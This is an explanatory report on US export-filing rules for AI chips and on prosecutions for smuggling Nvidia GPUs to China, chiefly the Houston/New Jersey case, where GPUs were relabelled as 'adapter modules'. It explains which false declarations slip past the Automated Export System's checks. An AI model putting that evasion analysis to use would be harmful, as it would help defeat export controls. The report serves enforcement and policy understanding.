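eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, the Census Bureau's list of fields as of August 2026, has 28 that every filing must include and others that depend on the shipment. These seven bear most directly on a chip's classification and destination.

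| Field | What it must contain | Always required? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | what the goods are, in English, in enough detail to check the tariff code | yes |
| Tariff code | the 10-digit number for the type of goods | yes |
| Value | the selling price plus the cost of getting the goods to the US port | yes |
| Ultimate consignee | the name and address of the person abroad who receives the goods | yes |
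| Country of ultimate destination | where the recipient will use, process or store the goods | yes |
| Licence code | the type of licence or exception, or NLR | yes |
| ECCN | the control list code | no |

Under BIS's own rules, the description should use the terms of the control list and, if the shipment has a licence, must match the description on the licence exactly. For a server or other product in one of the ".z" paragraphs, the description must begin with ".z". A truthful description of a Supermicro server with A100s would therefore begin by identifying it as containing a controlled AI chip.

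An honest filing may not show who will use the chips. If the foreign buyer is a reseller and the exporter does not know who the final customer is, the exporter correctly enters the reseller as the consignee. In a separate field, the exporter states whether the consignee is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or something else.

In the country field, an exporter who knows that the buyer will send the goods on, in the same form, to another country must enter that country. An exporter who does not know this enters the last country they know the goods will go to. The Census rules advise "special care" with Canada, Mexico, Panama, Hong Kong, Belgium, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands and Singapore, because American goods often pass through them. Exporting an H100 to Hong Kong or the Emirates already required a licence before November 2026, and exporting one to Singapore now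 does too. Exports to the other five still normally do not.

### When the ECCN may be blank

The Census rules list the ECCN as "conditional" and refer exporters to 15 CFR 758.1(g) for the condition. Under paragraph (g)(3), an exporter shipping as NLR must enter the ECCN if BIS controls the item for any reason "other than or in addition to anti-terrorism". If the goods are going to China, Russia or Venezuela, the exporter must enter the ECCN whatever the reason for control.

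Applied to the products in the previous section, the rule works like this:

| Goods shipped as NLR | To most countries | To China, Russia or Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| EAR99, such as the ATmega328P | may be blank | may be blank |
| Anti-terrorism controls only, such as the RTX 4090 D card (4A994.l) | may be blank | ECCN required |
| 3A090 or 4A090, such as the H100 | ECCN required | NLR not available, because the goods need a licence |

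The guidance on whether to write "EAR99" in the ECCN field can be confusing. A 2014 BIS rule in the Federal Register tells exporters to do so when they ship items under "no licence required" (NLR) that have a reason for control beyond anti-terrorism, and BIS repeats this in its step-by-step guide. But EAR99 goods have no reason for control, so they can never meet that condition. Customs and Border Protection's notice *Updated ACE AESTIR Appendix F Posted on CBP.gov* says only that "EAR99 may be reported as an ECCN". Exporters must write it when the goods travel under a licence or an exception, as when BIS licenses EAR99 goods for a company on the Entity List.

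On an NLR filing for a shipment to China, a blank ECCN field therefore means that the exporter is declaring the goods to be EAR99. For a shipment to Germany, it means that they are either EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and the filing does not show which. Many honest exporters leave the field blank, so a blank is not suspicious in itself. But if the shipment contains an H100, the blank is wrong for either destination, even though a shipment to Germany needs no licence.

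An exporter who leaves the field empty is still making a declaration. By using the NLR code, the exporter certifies that the shipment needs no licence, and anyone who files also represents that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". A false statement in a filing can be a separate violation from exporting without a licence.

### What the filing system rejects

The Automated Export System checks each filing it receives and returns a message. According to *Tips on How to Resolve AES Response Messages*, a government bulletin for filers, a "fatal" error means that the system has rejected the filing. The filer must correct the filing to receive an Internal Transaction Number, which confirms that the system has accepted it. Less serious messages, such as "verify" or "compliance alert", come with this number.

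A missing ECCN causes a fatal error in the Automated Export System (AES) if the licence code requires one. An ECCN in the wrong format also causes a fatal error, according to *Tips on How to Resolve AES Response Messages* (2022), as does a tariff code that does not exist, according to *How to Resolve Common AES Response Messages*. According to BIS's guide, an ECCN or destination that conflicts with the exporter's chosen licence exception will generally cause one as well. Customs and Border Protection's *Update to AESTIR Appendix A* set 25 September 2026 as the date when AES would start rejecting shipments that exceed the limits of a BIS licence.

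The most relevant check for AI chips compares the ECCN, the destination and the licence code on NLR filings. *Automated Export System Updates for No License Required (NLR) Filings* describes the check and gives filers six months before a mismatch becomes a fatal error. The check is good at catching exporters who classify a chip correctly but misunderstand the licence rules, such as those who enter 3A090, China and NLR. It does not catch an exporter who falsely declares a controlled chip as EAR99, because EAR99, China and NLR are consistent with each other.

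The other checks have the same limitation, because they compare parts of the filing with each other or with reference data. The system flags an unusual weight per unit for the tariff code, which might reveal a misdeclared product, but it issues only a "verify" message. It cannot tell whether an "adapter" is a GPU, or whether the consignee plans to send the goods to China.

### False items and false destinations

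An exporter can lie about the item, the destination or both. The table shows the effect of each combination for H100s actually going to China. "Removes the requirement" means only that the shipment appears to need no licence. The law applies to the real goods and the real destination, so the exporter needs a licence in all six cases.

| | China declared (true) | Country that needs no licence for an H100 declared (false) | Country that needs a licence for an H100 declared (false) |
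|---|---|---|---|
| **4A090.a declared (true)** | filing shows that a licence is needed | false destination removes the requirement | filing shows that a licence is needed |
| **EAR99 declared (false)** | false classification removes the requirement | false destination removes the requirement, and false classification hides the chips | false classification removes the requirement |

If an exporter declares the chips correctly but gives a false destination, the government at least has a record of the chips. An analyst could see that a small trading company had received several hundred H100s and ask why. The US filing system would not show a later shipment from that third country to China, because BIS tells companies that re-export goods from abroad to skip the filing steps. That shipment still needs a US licence.

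If the exporter also lies about the item, that record disappears, as with the alleged filings for Canada in the Houston case. An H100 normally needs no licence for Canada, so with Canada as the declared destination, the exporter would not have needed a false classification to avoid a licence requirement. The likely reason for it is concealment. A truthful ECCN would show inspectors that the box contained controlled chips, and would require the exporter to put a destination control statement on the invoice, a notice that US export rules apply to the goods. EAR99 goods do not need this notice, so a false designation also keeps the warning from freight companies and buyers who see the paperwork.

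The false classification has a different role when exporting the real chip to the declared country requires a licence. A correctly classified H100 declared for Malaysia in December 2026 needs a licence whether or not Malaysia is its final destination. Only the EAR99 designation makes the shipment appear not to need one.

### How the November rule changes the incentive

Suppose an exporter is sending H100s to China through Malaysia on 18 November 2026. If the filing gives the correct ECCN but falsely names Malaysia as the final destination, the shipment appears to need no licence. Two days later, the same filing would describe a shipment that needs a licence, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company. Applying for one would mean giving officials the buyer's name and the intended use, which somebody diverting chips wants to avoid. If the exporter still declares Malaysia, lying about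 the destination is no longer enough to avoid applying.

The November rule therefore probably gives smugglers a stronger reason to misclassify chips declared for the five countries. This is an inference from the rules, and the new requirement has been in force for little more than two weeks, too short a time for enforcement cases to test it.

The size of the effect depends on what smugglers were doing before. Those who already described GPUs as ordinary parts can keep using the same paperwork, although the false description now conceals a licence requirement as well as the chips. The rule mainly affects those who had been declaring the chips truthfully and lying only about their destination. Some of them may give up, since misclassifying the chips too would give inspectors another false statement to find. Others may declare a different country, which would leave the incentive to misclassify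 unchanged. BIS seems to have anticipated this by giving the Secretary of Commerce the power to add countries.

If more smugglers switch to false classifications, the government will lose some information. Truthful ECCNs on shipments to Malaysia or Singapore let officials count the chips going there and look for implausible buyers. Chips declared as EAR99 drop out of that count, so a fall in declared exports of 4A090 items to the five countries could mean that there is less diversion or that more of it is happening under another code.

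The diffusion rule would have had the same effect on a much larger scale. If exporting an H100 to any country had required a licence, smugglers could rarely have avoided the requirement by declaring a false destination, and misclassification would have become far more useful to them. The January 2026 policy makes misclassification less useful to an H200 seller whose Chinese customer BIS might approve, because a licence application now has some chance of success. It does not help buyers who would fail the review or who want B200s.

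Careless exporters are affected too. Until 18 November, a reseller who sent H100s to a local company in Singapore with the ECCN left blank was breaking a filing rule, but the shipments did not need a licence under the policy BIS was enforcing. Another shipment the following week with the same paperwork was an unlicensed export.

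## The Houston and New Jersey case: GPUs relabelled as adapters

The Houston paperwork comes from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation by BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI into the smuggling of Nvidia GPUs to China. The operation is the best documented case of AI chips leaving the United States under false descriptions. The buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty. Two BIS agents have described the rest of the network under oath, Christopher O'Neill in the complaint against Fanyue Gong and Tyler Fox in the complaint against Benlin Yuan. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and no jury has tested the agents' accounts. A complaint has to show only probable cause, which is a much lower standard than a conviction at trial requires.

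### Who was involved

The affidavits use labels such as "Houston Company-1" for most of the people and companies. The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, has identified many of them from Hsu's plea agreement and later court papers.

| Name | Label in the affidavits | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Houston Resident-1 and Houston Company-1 | bought GPUs with money from China and exported them (admitted) |
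| Lenovo | U.S. Global Technology Company | sold the GPUs to Hao Global |
| Fortune Global | Hong Kong Logistics Company | paid for GPUs and received them (alleged) |
| Shengda Global Service Technology | Shenzhen Technology Company | worked with Fortune Global on the shipments (alleged) |
| Fanyue Gong, owner of BeiBei Business Tech | the defendant; New York Technology Company | hired workers to relabel GPUs (alleged) |
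| Benlin Yuan, head of Asiacom Americas | the defendant; IT Company | arranged an inspection of the detained GPUs and stored others (alleged) |

The Wire China found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo told the outlet that it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about its identity and its compliance with export law.

Fortune Global and Shengda appear to be closely connected. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. O'Neill cites financial records that place the two in the same corporate network. Prosecutors named neither company as a defendant when they announced the case in December 2025.

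### Hsu's purchases

Hsu, a naturalised US citizen, founded Hao Global near Houston in 2014. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*, a local report based on the court papers, the company was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began buying controlled GPUs. Hao Global operated from a vacant office suite.

In the first order, Lenovo sold Hao Global 60 H100 baseboards with eight GPUs each for $10.8 million, or about $22,500 per GPU. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without the necessary licence.

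On 12 November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the boards, then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The boards went to Singapore on 25 November and then to Hong Kong. The description was false but fairly close to the truth, because a baseboard is the main part of an AI server. A reader might still have asked which chips were inside.

On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million towards the next order. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards. The full price was $55.6 million, for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand.

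BIS agents stopped the first 32 of these boards in Atlanta on 24 February. The court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* refer to "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", but the published accounts do not give the description or code Hsu used.

According to The Wire China, Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. On 14 March, 18 days after the Atlanta stop, Hao Global arranged to collect more GPUs from Lenovo's distribution centre, and the GPUs reached a New York warehouse the next day. Neither agent explains whether Lenovo knew about the stop by then. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the case raises the question of whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully.

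### Relabelling the GPUs

The warehouse operator took its instructions from a logistics company in China, whose orders usually gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Whenever a shipment arrived, the Chinese company sent "engineers", supposedly to test and inspect the goods.

O'Neill alleges that Gong hired these engineers to change the labels. Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, is a former IBM engineer whose company provides IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. On 2 April 2025, Gong added one of the engineers, whom the affidavits call Engineer-1, to a Chinese-language group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Over the following weeks, Gong posted warehouse addresses and told members when to work. On 29 April, Gong announced a job of 60 units, which O'Neill takes to mean baseboards. That evening,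 a member reported that all 60 were finished.

The new labels carried the brand name SANDKYAN. Agents searched for a company or product of that name and found none. A chat member with the username "4.32" asked for the measurements of an Nvidia product, explaining that the labels had to cover its barcode and trademark. On 8 May the same user said that the new labels would read "ADAPTER MODULE" and "MADE IN CHINA". Five days later, agents saw boxes labelled "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan".

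Engineer-1 told agents that Gong had paid for four or five of these jobs in cash or by cheque. Engineer-1 had seen videos about the export restrictions and suspected that the work "was not a good thing", but said that Gong never explained its purpose. Engineer-1 first spoke to agents after being arrested for entering the country illegally, which gave them a reason to shift the blame. But agents also have the chat messages as evidence, and an undercover agent watched the relabelling.

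Gong's knowledge may be harder to prove than Gong's part in the work. In the messages O'Neill quotes, "4.32" explains what the labels must cover, while Gong mostly arranges times and places. Three days after agents removed the GPUs, however, Engineer-1 joined another chat that included Gong. The chat's name described a label-changing service in New York for Fortune Global's equipment. If Gong knew the client was in Hong Kong and the workers were hiding Nvidia's name, the job would be hard to explain as routine testing.

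### What the export filings declared

After the goods were relabelled, trucks took them to a New York shipping company. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, the company filed export declarations for goods it described as "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board". It declared that no licence was required, left the ECCN blank and listed the final destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's international airport.

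The filings used NLR and left the ECCN blank, which treated the goods as if they were EAR99 or in a similarly low category. The published record does not show that anyone wrote "EAR99" in the filings. The agents say that the paperwork "misclassified" the goods, and the fields they describe contain a false description and no classification code.

The exporter named on the filings was a company with an address in Colorado. When agents went there, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and they could not find a valid bank account or any business activity for it. The company's contact person was an employee of Shengda. Staff at the New York shipping company said somebody in Hong Kong had directed the shipments.

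Agents also found a bill of lading, the carrier's record of a shipment, from between 11 and 16 March. It covered three pallets of "adapter groups" and named Fortune Global as the final recipient. The invoice showed that the Colorado company had sold Fortune Global 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". O'Neill believes these were Nvidia GPUs because the description matches the false ones on other GPU shipments in the case.

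That inference is reasonable, since agents later found GPUs in boxes with the same brand and description. But O'Neill does not report that anyone opened these boxes, and nobody has published a count of the GPUs that left as "adapters" during the two months of filings.

Hsu was probably not the only source. The first "adapter" filing, on 12 March, came three days before Hao Global's March delivery reached the New York warehouse. Some papers agents later found in New Jersey named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, and an invoice showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s for use in Australia.

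### The warehouse visits of May 2025

On 10 May 2025 agents interviewed a representative of the warehouse company and learned that 14 pallets were at its warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, and another 26 were on their way. The representative had watched the engineers work at least once and gave agents photographs of open boxes of Nvidia products. It is unclear what first led BIS to the company. Grunewald told The Wire China that somebody had reported the smuggling "out of the goodness of their heart", but neither affidavit identifies an informant.

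Two days later, an undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse and saw two workers covering Nvidia labels with SANDKYAN ones. The agent asked Engineer-1, in Mandarin, why the labels had to change. Engineer-1 said it was for "export purposes" and that they should not discuss what the export problems were. When the agent mentioned testing, Engineer-1 said nothing was wrong with the products.

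On 13 May the undercover agent returned with a colleague. All the pallets from the day before now had SANDKYAN labels with false serial and product numbers, and somebody had put new tape over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. BIS moved the goods to a government-controlled warehouse that day.

Fox values the baseboards and servers at about $30.3 million. They included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards and 31 Supermicro servers, most of which contained A100 baseboards. Agents could not identify the part and model of another 23 Nvidia baseboards because of the altered labels. BIS held these boards and already knew that they came from Nvidia. An airport inspector would have neither advantage and could have much more trouble finding the right ECCN.

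### The $1 million payment

The people waiting for the goods did not know that BIS had them and thought the undercover agent was a thief. On 20 May the agent began exchanging messages with a man who, according to The Wire China, was affiliated with Fortune Global. They agreed that the agent would release the goods for $1 million. The man asked for a false invoice to explain the payment and insisted on an inspection before the money was sent.

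Yuan, a Canadian citizen, ran Asiacom Americas, a data-centre services company in Virginia whose parent is in Beijing. On 21 May a colleague at the parent company added Yuan to a group chat about recovering the equipment. Fox alleges that Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of them Asiacom Americas employees. A Shengda employee asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not mention China or where the goods were going, and Yuan replied "Alright".

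The inspectors came on 27 May with an inventory and photographs of Nvidia baseboards before and after relabelling. The inventory included 91 H200 baseboards, the same number BIS had counted. After the inspection, the man from the chat confirmed that $1 million had gone to a Houston bank account that the US government had set up. Three trucks arrived the next morning, but BIS agents also came and formally detained the goods. A member of the chat told the others to dissolve the group and "Delete everyone."

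In early June, Yuan's colleagues discussed how to persuade BIS to release the equipment. One document considered presenting Asiacom Americas as the customer, with the goods coming from a company in Singapore or through a second Colorado company. It described the Colorado company as a shell that would not withstand close scrutiny, and suggested building it a website. It also listed the contracts and invoices for the supposed sales as missing.

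Fox treats these exchanges as evidence that Yuan helped to prepare a false story for BIS. Yuan's messages are less clear. On 28 May, Yuan asked what Fortune Global had to do with the goods and said the response should be "based on the facts". In a voice note on 7 June, Yuan warned that the dates on some documents were wrong and that the manipulation would be obvious. A jury could take this warning as an objection to fraud or as advice on avoiding detection. The instruction not to mention China is harder to explain, because Yuan accepted it before the inspection.

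### The 85 GPUs in Virginia

The second part of the case against Yuan concerns 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, stored at Asiacom Americas' office in Sterling, Virginia. An employee cooperating with BIS told agents about them on 28 May. The next day, somebody from Shengda asked the employee to remove the Nvidia labels and put new marks on the boxes. According to the employee, Yuan accepted removing the labels but did not want false ones added because they would look suspicious. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and gave them to the agents.

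A carrier collected the GPUs on 2 June and took them to a warehouse in New Jersey that normally handled only imports. Agents found them there the next day, now labelled as "Contactor controllers". A contactor is an electrically operated switch used, for example, to start motors. The packing slip named a German company as the recipient and gave the same Colorado address as the filings for Canada.

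After the agents' visit, the shipment had a new freight forwarder and new papers, and was now due to fly to Taiwan on 8 June. The commodity description was still "Contactors Controller", but the packing list and invoice listed the goods as "PCIE Modules". PCIe is a standard connection between computer parts, and many GPUs use it. BIS detained the shipment on 6 June. On 10 June, agents opened all 26 boxes and found the A100s.

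Fox remarks that PCIe modules are often EAR99 or fall under 5D002. (5D002 covers software, so Fox may have meant 5A002, the hardware equivalent.) "EAR99" appears nowhere else in either affidavit, and here it is an agent's comment on how such goods could be classified, not a quotation from the exporter's papers. The remark helps explain why the goods were described as they were, because a freight company that believed it was handling ordinary PCIe modules would have had little reason to expect them to need a licence.

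### How much was bought, exported and seized

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives $160 million as the minimum value of the GPUs that Hsu and others exported or attempted to export, though news reports often apply the figure to the whole case. Several smaller figures measure other things.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
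|---|---|---|
| $160.8 million | GPUs that Hsu and Hao Global bought or tried to buy, more than 7,000 in all | Covering Katy News |
| at least $60 million | GPUs that Hao Global bought from Lenovo | O'Neill |
| $53 million | what Hsu and Hao Global paid for GPUs | Covering Katy News |
| more than $50 million | wire transfers from China to Hsu and Hao Global | U.S. Department of Justice |
| about $50 million | GPUs that reached China, by prosecutors' estimate | Covering Katy News |
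| more than $50 million | Nvidia products and cash that the government seized in the whole investigation | U.S. Department of Justice |

Covering Katy News also reports that law enforcement stopped the full $160 million worth of GPUs, which cannot be right if $50 million worth reached China. U.S. Attorney Nicholas Ganjei gives a more plausible figure in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), saying the authorities kept about $100 million worth from going overseas.

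The published papers itemise only part of the seizure total. The New Jersey goods, the 85 A100s and the $1 million payment come to about $32 million, and the 32 baseboards from Atlanta would add roughly $6 million at the average price of Hsu's order. That leaves at least $12 million without a breakdown. It is also unclear how much of the New Jersey equipment belongs in the $160 million, since Hsu was not the only supplier.

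### The cases in December 2026

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and to a second offence that KEDT calls unlawful export "of information". This is probably what O'Neill calls "unlawful export information activities", which include knowingly submitting false information in an export filing. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the second offence. Hao Global faces probation and a fine of up to twice what it gained.

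A judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026, but no sentence appears to have been reported by early December. Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities in return for a possible reduction in sentence. Courts often sentence cooperating defendants only after the trials at which they might testify, which may explain the delay. Hsu's lawyers declined to comment when the plea became public.

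Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and Gong up to 10 for conspiring to smuggle goods. Their lawyers did not respond to The Wire China's questions.

Prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the same day that President Trump announced his decision to allow some H200 sales to China. In *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas described exports of the H100 and H200 to China as "strictly prohibited".

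One defendant's lawyers asked for records of Trump's deliberations. Judge Kenneth Hoyt indicated he would have grounds to dismiss the case if prosecutors did not produce them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. The Justice Department argued that the records were privileged. On 15 June 2026, Hoyt reversed himself and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). No verdict appears to have been reported by early December.

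The policy change may help the defendants' lawyers question how dangerous these exports were, but it is a weaker defence against the charges. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that prosecutors still have to enforce the law as it stood at the time of the exports.

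## What was falsified in other chip smuggling cases

In most other large AI chip cases, prosecutors allege lies about who would receive the chips or where they would go. They less often allege that someone disguised the hardware as something else, as they did in the Houston case.

This is partly because smugglers usually have to deceive a seller before they deceive the government. A manufacturer or distributor knows what it is selling, so a buyer gains nothing by lying to it about the item. But the seller relies heavily on the buyer to say who will use the chips and where. The smugglers have to describe the goods to the US government only later, and only if they or their agents handle the export.

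Courts have tested few of the allegations so far. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five US prosecutions with 14 defendants in total. Outcomes by 1 December included guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

### False items: ALX Solutions and two older cases

ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, is the closest parallel to the Houston case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang used ALX to export GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025. Prosecutors also allege that ALX was founded shortly after BIS began requiring licences for these chips.

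The evidence of false destinations covers at least 21 shipments, one in December 2024 and 20 or more before it. All went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, none of which paid ALX. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including a Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Agents who searched ALX's office also seized the defendants' phones and, prosecutors say, found messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law.

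The evidence that ALX falsely described the item is much weaker. It is one awkward sentence, in which the U.S. Department of Justice says ALX "falsely labeled" the December 2024 shipment as GPUs "subject to federal laws and regulations". The Department adds that the GPUs inside needed a licence for export to China.

The label would have been literally true, because every GPU in the United States is subject to federal laws and regulations. The Department probably means that ALX declared a less restricted kind of GPU. That would be a misclassification, but not necessarily as EAR99, since most modern GPUs below the 3A090 thresholds belong in 3A991.p or 4A994.l. The Department does not quote the label, give a classification code or specify whether the false statement was on the box or in the export filing, so it is not known whether ALX declared EAR99. The affidavit behind the complaint may contain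 the exact words, but it doesn't appear to be freely available online.

In December 2024 even an H100 normally needed no licence for Singapore or Malaysia, so ALX would not have needed a false label to avoid a licence requirement on paper. If ALX did misdescribe the chips, it probably did so to conceal them, as with the "adapters" declared for Canada.

The government's description of the product makes the "gaming card" defence look weak. Prosecutors quote the complaint and public information, which call the chip the "most powerful GPU chip on the market" and "designed specifically for AI applications". Neither defendant had entered a plea when the Department announced the case in August 2025, and each faced up to 20 years in prison.

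Two older chip cases ended in convictions, and both involved false descriptions or classifications. Peter Zuccarelli, who ran a small company in Texas, pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to smuggle radiation-hardened circuits to China and Russia. These chips keep working under the radiation in space, and the customers wanted them for the two countries' space programmes. Zuccarelli received about $1.5 million to buy the chips and told American suppliers that his own company was the end user. He repackaged the chips, declared them as "touch screen parts" and shipped them abroad without licences. In January 2018 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

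The other case is Arc Electronics, a Houston company that exported about $50 million worth of microelectronics and other technology to Russia from 2002. In October 2012 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Arc, a Moscow procurement firm and 11 people over exports to Russian military and intelligence agencies. Arc had claimed to make traffic lights. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants gave suppliers false information about who would use the goods, hid that they were exporters and falsely classified goods on export records. Arc's owner, Alexander Fishenko, pleaded guilty in 2015 and was sentenced to ten years in 2016.

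In both cases, suppliers were given false information about the users, and the government was given false information about the items. The same happened in the Houston case, where Hsu gave Lenovo false users and a shell company later declared "adapters" in export filings.

### False destinations: Janford Realtor and EarthMade

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used Janford Realtor, a company they owned in Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never handled a property sale. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, who lived in Tampa on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied some of the GPUs.

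The indictment covers four exports between September 2023 and November 2025. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China. Fox's figures for the A100s in Virginia imply a price of roughly $7,800 per chip, which would make the 400 exported chips worth about $3.1 million.

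Prosecutors describe falsified paperwork and fake contracts, but the only lie they specify is about the destination. In the announcement, they do not allege that anyone described the GPUs as other goods or gave them a false code. An A100 declared for Malaysia or Thailand needed no licence at the time. Ho faces the most charges, including four counts of export violations and nine of money laundering.

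EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California, allegedly used the same kind of route on a much larger scale. Its owner, Greg Lui, is accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the paperwork named permissible end users and destinations. Prosecutors call it "false paperwork", a term that could also cover a false item description.

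Lui and others allegedly bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to have them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator later admitted to an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

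If prosecutors can prove that admission, it would show that the declared destination was not the final one, but not how EarthMade had classified the servers. Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

### False users: the Thai buyers and the Taiwanese servers

Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers for China by inventing customers in Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages from the court records. In March 2024, Kelly sent Zheng what looked like a sales pitch to potential partners, which mentioned buyers in China. Zheng allegedly told Kelly to delete those lines because they would attract US government attention.

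The three had allegedly been working together since May 2023. That October, English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. The order failed because of a company's compliance checks. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, but that failed too. In their group chat, they allegedly discussed how to persuade compliance staff that the users were in Thailand.

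No servers reached China through these orders, so nobody had to describe them in an export filing. The case is good evidence of how buyers try to deceive sellers, but it doesn't show whether the group would have misclassified the servers when exporting them. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. When Gerut wrote in May, Zheng was in custody without bail and the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

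Prosecutors in Taiwan make a similar allegation about the user. On 24 August 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted nine people over an order for 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the Taiwanese subsidiary of Super Micro, which makes Supermicro servers, sold these systems only to approved buyers, who had to sign a promise not to resell them to customers in places such as China. An order of eight or more servers also triggered a site inspection.

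The trading company Flying Tiger Tech allegedly obtained approval and declared that it would use all 130 servers in Taiwan. It ordered them through Albatron Technology, a listed distributor, which allegedly kept Super Micro from examining Flying Tiger directly. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers entered China.

The prosecutors also allege that the scheme got past customs controls, but the public reports on the false user do not show that anyone misdescribed the servers. Taiwan has its own export rules, so a false customs description there would not necessarily involve an American classification code.

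### False evidence for inspectors: Super Micro and Megaspeed

The largest case by value concerns Super Micro's own sales. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Super Micro sold servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, and often shipped them there from the United States through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for customers in China.

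The servers contained B200, H100 and H200 GPUs, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. The main false statement was that Company-1 would use the servers itself. The unmarked boxes hid the contents only after the servers had left the United States. Super Micro knew what it was exporting, and the defendants had no obvious reason to change the US classification.

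Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors valued the U.S.-assembled servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 at no less than $510 million.

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team held up shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Prosecutors say Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

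The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers in case an auditor asked to see the real ones. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers, but the real ones had allegedly already gone to China. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies to deceive the Commerce Department. On 18 December 2025, the day before a government inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

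The stickers in this case made worthless copies look like controlled servers, whereas workers in New Jersey allegedly covered Nvidia's labels to make controlled GPUs look like ordinary parts. Only the New Jersey relabelling supported a false description for export.

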